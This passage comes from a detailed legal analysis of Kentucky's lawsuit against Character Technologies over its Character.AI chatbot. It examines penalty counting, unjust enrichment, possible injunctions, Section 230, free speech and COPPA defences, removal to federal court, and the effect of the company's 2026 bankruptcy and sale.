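| 28,000 underage accounts | 28,000 | $56 million | $560,000 |

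The allegations against Character Technologies are far more serious than a misleading employment rate. A judge who found them proved would have good reason to impose a penalty much higher than $20 per violation, so the $20 column is not a prediction.

The statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation when a company targets a vulnerable person aged 60 or older, but it does not raise the penalty for conduct aimed at children.

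### How have courts elsewhere counted?

Courts in other states have reached large penalty totals in different ways. In 2019, a Washington judge found that the cable and internet company Comcast had broken the state's consumer law more than 445,000 times, mostly by charging customers for a service plan without their consent. The judge ordered Comcast to pay about $9.1 million, or roughly $20 per violation.

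In 2022, another Washington judge imposed a high penalty for each of a small number of violations by Meta, which had failed to disclose information about political advertisements. The judge fined the company $30,000 for each of 822 violations, about $24.7 million in total. That case involved a campaign finance law, so it is a looser comparison.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over children's safety is the closest in subject to Kentucky's case. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a consumer law that allows up to $5,000 per violation. The jury must therefore have counted at least 75,000 violations.

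These decisions show that courts are willing to count violations by customer or user when the law allows it, but they don't bind a Kentucky judge, and the statutes differ. In Kentucky, the dispute is over whether the law allowed this before April 2026.

### How does the unjust enrichment claim work?

Count V concerns what the defendants gained rather than how many times they broke the law. In *Jones v. Sparks* (2009), the Kentucky Court of Appeals listed three elements of unjust enrichment:

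1. The defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense.
2. The defendant appreciated the benefit, meaning that it knew of the benefit and accepted it.
3. It would be unfair to let the defendant keep the benefit without paying for its value.

If a customer accidentally pays a plumber twice and the plumber keeps both payments, all three elements are easy to see. Kentucky's claim fits them less clearly. The state says its residents gave the company subscription fees, personal data and a "monetizable audience", but the state itself gave the company none of these. It is suing on the residents' behalf under its *parens patriae* power, and a judge would have to accept that this satisfies the "plaintiff's expense" element.

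Subscription fees are an obvious benefit to the company. Children's conversations are harder to value because most individual chats probably made no measurable difference to the model, though a large collection of them could be worth a lot. LaMDA's developers paid people to rate conversations, so the company may have saved money by learning from its users instead. Kentucky could measure the benefit by that saving, or by what a willing buyer would pay for similar data collected with proper consent.

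Character Technologies can answer that its users got a free chatbot in return. It may also point to its terms of service, because Kentucky courts generally reject unjust enrichment claims when an express contract covers the same subject. That argument is weaker for children, who can usually cancel their contracts.

To estimate Kentucky's share of the subscription revenue, suppose the company earned $40 million from US subscribers over the relevant years. That figure is invented, but the method would work with the real one:

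1. Kentucky has about 1.35% of the US population, which gives $540,000. Billing addresses would be more accurate.
2. Minors hold about a tenth of the company's US accounts. If they subscribed as often as adults, their part would be $54,000.
3. The court might then deduct the cost of providing the service. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a federal securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court limited disgorgement to net profits. If Character Technologies spent more than it earned, little or nothing might remain.

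The state would want to include the 2024 licensing deal with Google. Megan Garcia alleged that the deal was worth $2.7 billion, and 1.35% of that is about $36 million. But Google also rehired the founders, and the model had learned from large amounts of other text. Kentucky would have to separate the value of its children's chats from everything else Google paid for, which seems nearly impossible without Character.AI's training records.

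The company could also object that Kentucky does not need Count V. In *Grzyb v. Evans* (1985), a case about a dismissed employee, the Kentucky Supreme Court held that when a statute both forbids something and provides a civil remedy, the injured person is limited to that remedy. The state can reply that unjust enrichment is an independent claim that existed long before the Consumer Protection Act, and that a plaintiff may plead alternative claims. A judge could reasonably let Count V continue for now and later prevent the state from recovering the same money twice.

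Count V would be most useful if Kentucky proved that the company broke the law but not that it did so willfully. The state could not then get a civil penalty, but it might still recover the company's gains. If the state proves no unlawful conduct, Count V probably fails too, because the state bases the alleged unfairness on its other claims.

### What could an injunction require?

Kentucky asks the court to forbid future "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices" in the design, promotion and distribution of Character.AI in the state, and to bar further violations of the Consumer Protection Act. Both requests mostly repeat what the Act already requires.

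Judge Shepherd would probably narrow the orders the state requests. Kentucky's Civil Rule 65.02 requires an injunction to be specific and to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail. Engineers could not easily tell whether they were obeying an order to be fair, and the company could face a penalty if they guessed wrong. The state's declared goal of making the technology "safe going forward" has the same problem, because no chatbot is perfectly safe.

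A workable order would name particular features and ways to check them:

| Problem the state alleges | A more specific order | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Children evade the age check | Keep minors out of open-ended chat, test the age check independently and report how many it misses | The court would have to choose an acceptable error rate |
| Stories shows minors sexual or violent scenes | Block defined types of content on minors' accounts and test random samples | Filters will still make mistakes |
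| Safety claims mislead parents | Remove claims the company cannot support and show a plain warning at sign-up | The warning must stay accurate as the product changes |
| Characters pose as therapists | Stop characters from claiming professional qualifications to minors | Some users will write such characters anyway |
| The company uses children's chats without consent | Delete the chats or get valid consent, and keep them out of future training | Deletion does not undo earlier training |

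The company may argue that KRS 367.190 lets a court prohibit an unlawful practice but not redesign a product. The state can often overcome this objection by phrasing a requirement as a prohibition. For example, the judge could prohibit the company from offering open-ended chat in Kentucky unless it uses an age check that meets a stated standard. The company could then either improve its age check or withdraw the feature there.

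The order would apply only to Kentucky, but Character Technologies might change the product nationwide because running a separate version for about 1% of its users could cost more than it is worth.

Kentucky also wants the injunctions to cover successors, assigns, parent companies and anyone acting in concert with the defendants. This is one of its more important requests because the Illinois Attorney General and other states have warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the word "successors" in such an order reaches people who are closely identified with the original party or who help it evade the order, so it does not automatically bind everyone who buys something from the company. A buyer that takes over the whole service would be much easier to bind than one that buys a few servers.

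Each breach of an injunction could cost the company up to $25,000, and the state would not have to prove that the breach was willful. If the order barred minors from open-ended chat and the company let in 40 users it knew were minors, the maximum might be $1 million, counting one breach per user. The April amendment does not settle how to count breaches, because its definition of a violation applies only to the $2,000 penalties. Judge Shepherd could avoid another argument like National's by stating in the order whether the court will count breaches by user, day or message.

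## What defences are available, and how have courts treated them?

Character Technologies has a serious free speech defence against any claim that would punish it for what its chatbots wrote, but a much weaker one against claims about its advertising or its handling of children's data. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content provided by someone else, is a poor fit because the company's own model writes the replies. The Kentucky case has no reported ruling on either defence.

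### What has happened in the Kentucky court?

Three filings in Franklin Circuit Court are publicly known: the complaint and the motion to seal it, both from January 2026, and the unredacted complaint from October. News coverage and the parties' statements mention no move to federal court, motion to dismiss, answer, ruling or trial date. The docket may contain filings that nobody has reported.

Kentucky's rules give a defendant 20 days after service to respond, so the company presumably either filed a response or got more time. Settlement talks could explain the lack of visible activity, since the states later told the bankruptcy court that they had been negotiating with the company. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). That filing raises the separate question of whether the automatic stay halts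 the lawsuit.

Nine months without a ruling would not be unusual. Attorney General Coleman sued TikTok under the same Consumer Protection Act in October 2024, and TikTok moved to dismiss in January 2025. Judge Kathryn Gabhart denied the motion 13 months later in the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

Gabhart's order is the best indication of how a Kentucky judge might treat Character Technologies' defences, though Judge Shepherd does not have to follow another trial court. Gabhart applied Kentucky's lenient test, which allows dismissal only if the plaintiff could not win on any facts it might prove. She did not require the detail that Kentucky requires in fraud cases. She also accepted that substantial injury without countervailing benefits was enough to plead an unfair practice, and did not discuss the Act's narrower word, "unconscionable". The same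 approach from Shepherd would help Coleman with the hardest part of Count I, at least at the start of the case.

The known defences of Character Technologies and its founders come from other lawsuits. In Florida, the company argued that the First Amendment barred Megan Garcia's claims. In Texas, the founders contested jurisdiction, and the company tried to send a family's claims to private arbitration. The arbitration argument would be weak against Kentucky, because the state never agreed to the terms of service. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer even though the worker had signed an arbitration agreement.

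Character.AI could raise three defences in Kentucky that it has not publicly raised there: Section 230, federal preemption (the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law), and the missing 30-day notice under the Consumer Data Protection Act. JD Supra's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* also pointed out the missing notice.

### Is a chatbot's reply "provided by another"?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on a local forum, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the forum. The protection applies to state-law claims, including those brought by an attorney general.

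A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore provide the same content, and a service that helps create it loses its protection.

Character Technologies would probably argue first that its users are responsible for what they write, which includes many of the characters and half of every conversation. It could cite *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), in which the federal appeals court covering Kentucky threw out a Kentucky teacher's $338,000 verdict against a gossip website. The site's operator had chosen which users' posts to publish and added his own comments, but the court held that he had not materially contributed to what made the posts defamatory. By that reasoning, letting users define a cruel character in a text box does not make the company responsible for what they type.

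But users don't write the characters' replies. Suppose one user defines a strict ballet teacher, and a teenager tells the character that she feels heavy. If the character recommends a dangerous diet, that advice comes from a model the company built and trained, not from either user.

The defence is stronger when users supply more of the harmful text. A character's creator can write its opening greeting word for word, and the company could reasonably claim protection for a vile greeting that its app only displayed. A character defined as a promoter of anorexia is a harder case, because the model writes the advice on a theme the user supplied. The company would say that the user's contribution made the reply harmful. Kentucky would answer that the company loses protection if it is responsible even "in part" for the reply.

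I think Kentucky has the better argument on Section 230 for most chats, but its legal support is thin. The Kentucky Attorney General cites no court decision holding that Section 230 does not cover AI output, only a *Harvard Law Review* article that says it "likely" does not. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but the Supreme Court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

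The state also argues that many of its claims do not treat the company as a publisher, because they concern the company's design decisions and its own statements about safety. Gabhart accepted that argument in the case against TikTok, noting that the state's theory did not depend on "the contents of any particular video or post".

She cited *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) for the rule on design claims, but that case is about a broken promise. A woman alleged that a Yahoo employee had promised to remove fake profiles of her, and the appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but not a claim based on the promise. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is a better source for the design rule. There, the same court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Kentucky can use *Barnes* to support its claims about the company's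 safety assurances and *Lemmon* for those about features such as the age check.

Kentucky can't reuse all of Gabhart's reasoning, because its case against Character.AI depends heavily on the contents of particular chats. For claims based on those chats, the state has to show that the company helped create the replies.

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case. This may be because a Section 230 defence would treat the chatbot's replies as somebody else's content, which conflicts with a free speech argument that they are the company's own protected expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. Courts disagree about that reasoning. The company could also avoid part of the conflict by basing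 its free speech argument on its users' right to receive the replies.

### What did the Florida court decide about free speech?

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as legislation, because a court judgment can punish speech just as a statute can. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies argued that this protection covers a chatbot's words. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," it told the court, according to Courthouse News.

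According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the company argued in its motion that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that Garcia's requested changes to the chatbots would violate users' right to receive speech.

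Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on 21 May 2025. The case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage, so she had no evidence about how the model worked. Her reasoning had three main steps:

1. Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, including their right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as the Free Speech Center reported.
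2. It was not enough to say that Character.AI resembled books, films or video games. The company had to explain *how* it resembled them in a way that mattered to the First Amendment.
3. The company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", so she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage".

While the parties gathered evidence, Conway left open whether large language models are speech, as MLex reported. Courthouse News went further than she did, reporting that she had said they "are not speech".

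Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others continue, Legal Newsline reported. Those included claims under Florida's deceptive practices law and for unjust enrichment, the two closest to Kentucky's. She also allowed the product liability claims so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. That distinction is much harder to apply to a character's reply than to a missing age check.

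Free speech advocates quickly criticised the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it a mistake, and a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that defence lawyers would read the phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, described AI as an "integral and pervasive tool for communication" whose legal status has profound implications for free speech.

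The critics' strongest argument is that a right to receive information does not obviously depend on who produced it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had First Amendment rights. An adult who wants to read a model's answer about tax policy has a similar interest, even if no human chose the words.

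In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company hands its decisions to an AI tool. Character Technologies could respond with evidence that its engineers train the model to write in a certain way. But that evidence would also help Kentucky, which says the company controls the model's replies and should be held responsible for them.

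A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal a refusal to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Character Technologies therefore asked for permission to appeal immediately. Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, backed the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did FIRE. Garcia settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling on the question.

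Lawyers were still disputing the free speech defence in other cases in autumn 2026. That October, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argued in federal court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from her claims about ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Kentucky can cite Conway's decision as a reason to let its case proceed, but not as a holding that chatbot replies are unprotected.

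### What if the chats are protected speech?

If Judge Shepherd decided the chatbots' replies were speech, Kentucky's unfairness claim would be in much more danger than the rest of its case. That claim seeks to penalise the company partly for what its chatbots wrote, and courts are very suspicious of penalties based on the content of speech.

The company has a useful precedent from Kentucky. After a 14-year-old shot and killed three girls at a school near Paducah in 1997, the girls' families sued companies behind violent video games, a film and websites he had used. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected the claims under Kentucky law. It held that the companies owed the girls no duty of care and that the ideas and images in their works were not "products", and it warned that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems.

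Kentucky can answer that a film shows every viewer the same scenes, whereas a chatbot replies to a particular person over weeks, using what that person has said, which may include mentions of suicide. This makes the chats more like private pressure, and courts have allowed punishment for some speech of that kind. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts' highest court upheld a young woman's conviction for pressuring her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself.

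But the limits are uncertain even when a human is speaking. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who sought out suicidal people online, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide but upheld the ban on "assisting" it. Some of the replies Kentucky quotes would count as encouragement, and whether they also amounted to assistance would depend on the full exchange.

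The state's claims about sexual role-play with minors are probably the hardest to defeat on free speech grounds. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states restrict the sale of sexual material to minors even when adults could buy it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites check users' ages. But the Court has treated violent material differently. It struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and stressed that children have free speech rights too.

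These cases also affect what an injunction could require. An order to keep sexual content away from minors would be fairly easy to defend. An order to keep minors out of open-ended chat would also block conversations about subjects like homework and football, so the company could argue that it restricted far too much speech. The company already keeps minors out of open-ended chat voluntarily, as a private business may, but a court that ordered it to do so would have to justify the order under the First Amendment.

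### Why do false safety claims get less protection?

Kentucky's deception claim is about how Character.AI marketed its product, rather than the content of its chatbots' conversations. A state generally can't punish a bookshop for the plot of a gruesome novel it sells, but it can punish the shop for labelling that novel "suitable for five-year-olds" to sell more copies.

In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court gave two main reasons for treating advertising differently from other speech. Sellers usually know more about their products than anyone else and can check a claim before making it. They also need advertising to make money, so a rule against lying is unlikely to silence them. Four years later, in *Central Hudson*, the Court said that the First Amendment protects advertising because it informs people, so misleading advertising gets no protection.

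Gabhart relied on this rule when TikTok cited *Moody*. She said the state was alleging deceptive business practices, not trying to force TikTok to carry or remove particular videos. She left open that the evidence might show the claims intrude on TikTok's editorial choices.

The rule doesn't cover everything that Kentucky calls deceptive. A statement in the company's Safety Center looks fairly commercial, since the product has a paid subscription. Shazeer's podcast remarks are less like advertising because he was also discussing the science and his own predictions, so a judge might give them fuller protection.

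An order to add a warning would raise a separate question under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which usually lets the government require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its service. A warning that characters may produce sexual content despite the company's filters would probably qualify if the state proved that claim. The evidence that the app causes depression is too weak for a warning that says so to qualify.

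### Could the company move the case to federal court?

A defendant can "remove" a case from state to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Character Technologies might prefer a federal court because federal judges require more factual detail in a complaint. Neither of the two usual grounds for removal fits this case well.

The first ground for moving the case to federal court is that it arises under federal law. Kentucky avoided this by disclaiming any federal claims, and a federal defence is not enough to make a case arise under federal law. In the leading case, *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908), a railroad stopped honouring a Kentucky couple's free lifetime passes after Congress restricted them. The Supreme Court held that the case did not belong in federal court, because the federal statute was relevant only to the railroad's expected defence. By the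 same rule, Character Technologies can't get into federal court by raising Section 230 or the First Amendment as a defence.

Count III gives the company a slightly better argument. The state says its case does not "turn on the necessary interpretation of federal law", but the Consumer Data Protection Act's rule for known children comes from COPPA. It would be hard for a court to decide whether the company followed that rule without interpreting COPPA.

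Under *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a state claim can belong in federal court if it necessarily raises a disputed and substantial federal issue and hearing it there would not upset the balance between federal and state courts. The company could probably show that the issue is necessary and disputed, but the other requirements are harder to meet. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), the Supreme Court kept a negligence claim out of federal court even though it relied on a violation of federal drug-labelling law. Kentucky's legislature chose to borrow COPPA's standard, and many other state laws also borrow federal standards.

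The second ground is diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. Character Technologies is a citizen of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its main office, so a Kentucky parent suing for a large enough sum could end up in federal court. But the Supreme Court settled in *Postal Telegraph Cable Co. v. Alabama* (1894) that a state is not a citizen of any state, so diversity jurisdiction does not cover a suit that a state brings in its own name.

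The company could argue that Kentucky consumers are the real plaintiffs because they would receive any restitution. That argument seems unlikely to work, since the state mainly wants injunctions and penalties. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a related attempt to use a federal law on mass lawsuits to move an attorney general's case to federal court, even though he sought restitution for citizens.

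Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest recent test of removal to federal court. In September 2026, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court after considering the state's consumer protection claims, Dickerson reported. Like Kentucky's lawsuit, it involved COPPA and children's privacy, which is the similarity that matters most for removal. The order does not bind a judge in Kentucky, but it makes Character.AI's chances of removal look worse.

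Character Technologies may also be too late to remove the case to federal court. A defendant normally has 30 days from service to do so, and the unredacted complaint added facts but no new legal claims. A separate statute allows removal of some lawsuits connected to a bankruptcy, but it excludes a government's action to enforce its police or regulatory power, which is how Kentucky would describe this lawsuit.

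### Does federal law override Kentucky's claims?

COPPA's preemption clause bars states from imposing liability for activities the law covers if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities" under COPPA. The clause therefore does not forbid every state claim about children's data.

In *Jones v. Google* (2022), children sued under state law, alleging that Google had tracked them on YouTube without their parents' consent. A federal appeals court held that COPPA did not preempt state claims based on the same conduct that COPPA prohibits, because it did not regard an extra state remedy as inconsistent with COPPA. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, later supported that reading.

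That reasoning protects Count III where it concerns children the company knew were under 13, because Kentucky's rule for them is the same as COPPA's. Count II is more vulnerable because the state wants to hold the company responsible for younger children's data even when the company didn't know a particular child's age. Character Technologies could fairly call that inconsistent with COPPA's actual-knowledge rule. Kentucky could answer by showing that parts of Character.AI were directed at children, or that the company deceived parents about its data practices.

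COPPA sets no consent rule for teenagers, and the company could argue that Congress deliberately left the collection of their data unregulated. The state answers that COPPA's preemption clause covers only activities the act describes, and collecting teenagers' data is not one of them. The state's reading is closer to the text.

Efforts to override state AI laws in general are a more distant threat. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules as part of a budget bill. Senators proposed a compromise with a shorter pause and an exception for children's online safety, but critics said its other wording would undercut the exception. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

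President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told his advisers to propose legislation overriding state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, with an exception for otherwise lawful "child safety protections". The order does not clearly extend that exception to the task force's lawsuits.

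An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Laws against state AI regulation would also be hard to apply to Kentucky's case, because the Consumer Protection Act is a general consumer law from 1972. A future federal statute could still affect the case if Congress wrote it broadly enough to displace general consumer laws when they are applied to AI. The case could then depend on the statute's child safety exception, which wouldn't protect claims under the Consumer Protection Act if it covered only laws written specifically for children.

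### Which counts would each defence defeat?

None of these defences would clearly end the whole case. The deception half of Count I is the hardest to defeat, because it concerns the company's own statements to the public.

| Defence, if it succeeded | What it would defeat | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | The parts of Count I, and of Count V, that depend on harmful replies | Claims about safety statements, the age check and data |
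| First Amendment protection for the chats | Most of the unfairness claim in Count I, except perhaps sexual content sent to minors | Deception about safety; Counts II to IV |
| First Amendment protection for the company's public statements | Deception claims based on opinions, predictions and interviews | Deception claims based on factual statements to customers |
| COPPA preemption | Parts of Count II, and any part of Counts III and IV that goes beyond COPPA for children under 13 | Count I's safety claims; Count III where it matches COPPA |
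| No 30-day notice | Count III, probably only until the state gives notice and refiles | Every other count |
| Removal to federal court | Nothing; it changes the court | All five counts |

Count V, for unjust enrichment, would narrow along with the other counts. If the state could no longer rely on the chats, it could still seek money the company made by misleading subscribers or using children's data unlawfully.

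## What does Character.AI's bankruptcy do to the case?

Kentucky can probably still pursue its case against Character Technologies to a judgment, but it may collect little or nothing from the company. A new owner is also about to acquire the app through the bankruptcy, and it would not automatically be liable for what happened before it took over. The two founders have not filed for bankruptcy, so the state can ordinarily keep pursuing them.

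### Why did the company file?

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Attorney General Coleman filed the unredacted complaint. Chapter 11 lets a company keep running under a judge's supervision while it restructures its debts or, as here, sells what it owns. Judge Brendan L. Shannon is overseeing the bankruptcy case, number 26-11603.

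In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the Character.AI Team blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." The company hoped for a bid that would keep the platform open and said it would otherwise shut it down. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is roughly $100 million a year, so the company would have been in serious financial trouble even without the lawsuits.

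The unredacted complaint probably did not cause the bankruptcy filing. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* mentions a services agreement with Disney dated 18 September, almost three weeks before Coleman restored the redacted passages. But the company's legal problems made it harder to sell. Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) reports that the company's banker said litigation and regulatory risk had put off bidders. Kentucky's lawsuit may therefore have reduced the money available to pay the state's own claim.

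### Who is buying what?

The company is selling two packages. Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owns. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy the website, the apps, the brand and the AI models.

Both buyers began as "stalking horses", bidders that make the opening offer in a bankruptcy auction and usually receive a fee if they are outbid. A coalition of states and the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, objected to the sale rules. Judge Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*), and he approved the rules on 4 November. Disney kept a $700,000 fee, and any rival had to offer at least $21.7 million. Character.AI did drop a clause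 that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the platform. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Judge Shannon approved the bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A fund it manages, Octave Fund I, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

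The auction on 1 December raised the price considerably. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million. If that deal collapses, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead. Judge Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, so neither is final. Character Technologies expects to complete them around 31 December.

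The new owner may start with few people who know the product. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, Harrison Dupré reported. Under Smirks and Pangs' November contract, the only employee it had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Smirks and Pangs can recruit other staff, but somebody will need to run the filters and age checks from the first day.

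### Does the bankruptcy halt the lawsuit?

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it. Without the stay, the first creditor to collect could leave nothing for the rest.

Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code lets governments start or continue a case to enforce their "police and regulatory power" even after the defendant files for bankruptcy. That power covers laws such as those on health, safety and consumer protection. Federal law also requires a bankrupt company to keep obeying state law while it operates.

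Courts commonly use two tests to decide whether a case fits the exception:

1. Is the government protecting the public, or mainly its own financial interest? A state that sues a bankrupt tenant for unpaid rent is acting like any other landlord. If it sues to stop the tenant from selling contaminated food, it is acting as a regulator.
2. Is the government enforcing public policy, or mainly settling somebody's private rights?

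Most of Kentucky's case should pass both tests. The state wants to stop allegedly deceptive and unfair practices, and asking for penalties does not make it an ordinary creditor. In *Commerce Oil* (1988), the federal appeals court covering Kentucky let Tennessee continue a water pollution case against a bankrupt oil company, even though Tennessee wanted money as well as compliance.

The claims for repayment are less secure. In *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), the same court refused to apply the exception to a U.S. Labor Department lawsuit because its main effect would have been to help particular workers recover unpaid wages. Character Technologies could make a similar argument about refunds for subscribers, and perhaps about the whole unjust enrichment claim in Count V. Kentucky can answer that taking away unlawful profits deters other companies. A court could also pause the request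 for refunds and let the rest of the case continue.

News coverage of the bankruptcy does not mention a ruling on whether the stay applies to Kentucky's lawsuit. The state can continue without permission if its case fits the exception, but if it is wrong about that, a court could undo whatever it has won in the meantime. Kentucky could avoid that risk by asking Judge Shannon for a ruling first.

Even if a lawsuit fits the exception, Judge Shannon has a general power to block it if it seriously threatens the bankruptcy process, although he would need a better reason than the cost of defending it. The company may also become less willing to fight the lawsuit. Once it has sold the app, a finding that the app was unlawful would no longer hurt its business, and its other creditors would bear most of the cost of a penalty. It might therefore agree to a settlement that it would have rejected a year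 ago. Judge Shannon would have to approve the settlement, and those creditors could object.

### Could Kentucky collect a penalty?

The exception lets a state enforce a judgment "other than a money judgment". If Judge Shepherd ordered the company to stop a practice, Kentucky could enforce that order immediately. If he imposed a $20 million penalty, the state could not seize the company's bank account and would have to claim the money in Delaware alongside its other creditors.

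An order is not necessarily a money judgment just because it costs a company money to obey. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the federal appeals court covering Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order that required a bankrupt mining company to repair environmental damage. By the same reasoning, Kentucky could enforce an order for better age checks even if they were expensive.

Government agencies normally have 180 days from the bankruptcy filing to submit a claim, so Kentucky has until about 10 April 2027. The state is unlikely to have a judgment by then, but it can submit a claim before any court has decided the amount. If waiting for the Kentucky trial would delay payments to all creditors, Judge Shannon can estimate the claim himself. The penalty might then depend on a short hearing in Delaware, where the dispute over how to count violations would matter as much as it would at trial.

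Creditors are paid in a fixed order, and each group usually has to receive everything it is owed before the next gets anything:

1. Lenders with collateral are paid from the property that secures their loans.
2. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees and the expense of running the business during the case.
3. Some debts have priority, including certain wages and taxes.
4. Ordinary unsecured creditors, such as unpaid suppliers, share what remains.

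A consumer protection penalty has no special priority, so Kentucky can normally hope for the fourth group at best. If the company moved to Chapter 7, the simpler form of liquidation, the Bankruptcy Code would rank most penalties lower still, behind ordinary unsecured debts. It does this because a penalty is meant to punish the company, but by then the money would come from its creditors, including suppliers who have lost real money.

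Chapter 11 has no such automatic rule. In *CF&I Fabricators* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court could not rank a penalty behind other claims just because it was a penalty. Suppliers would still have a strong bargaining position, because a Chapter 11 plan generally has to give each creditor who votes against it at least as much as a Chapter 7 liquidation would.

Suppose $15 million is left for unsecured creditors, and they are owed $50 million in ordinary claims plus a $20 million penalty to Kentucky. If the penalty ranks equally with the other claims, each creditor receives about 21 cents on the dollar, and Kentucky gets about $4.3 million. If it ranks behind them, Kentucky gets nothing.

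Those amounts are invented, but cash is clearly limited. The winning bids include $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing money at its earlier rate, it would use up more than $20 million between its filing and the end of December. According to Rijo, Disney had also paid $7.5 million by the time of the filing, and if that counts towards its price, the company has less left to receive. Families and other states may also have claims.

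Penalties for the company's conduct after 12 October could rank higher, as a cost of running the business during the bankruptcy. But the appeals court covering Delaware refused to treat a criminal fine that way in *Tri-State Clinical Laboratories* (1999), so Kentucky could not count on it. Any such penalties would also cover only a short period.

A company that sells everything and closes still owes its remaining debts, but it would have nothing left to pay Kentucky with.

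### Are the founders protected too?

The automatic stay protects the company that filed, so Kentucky can ordinarily continue its case against Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. If the state won, it could collect from them personally without waiting alongside the company's other creditors in the Delaware bankruptcy. It would still have to overcome their likely objection that a Kentucky court has no jurisdiction over them.

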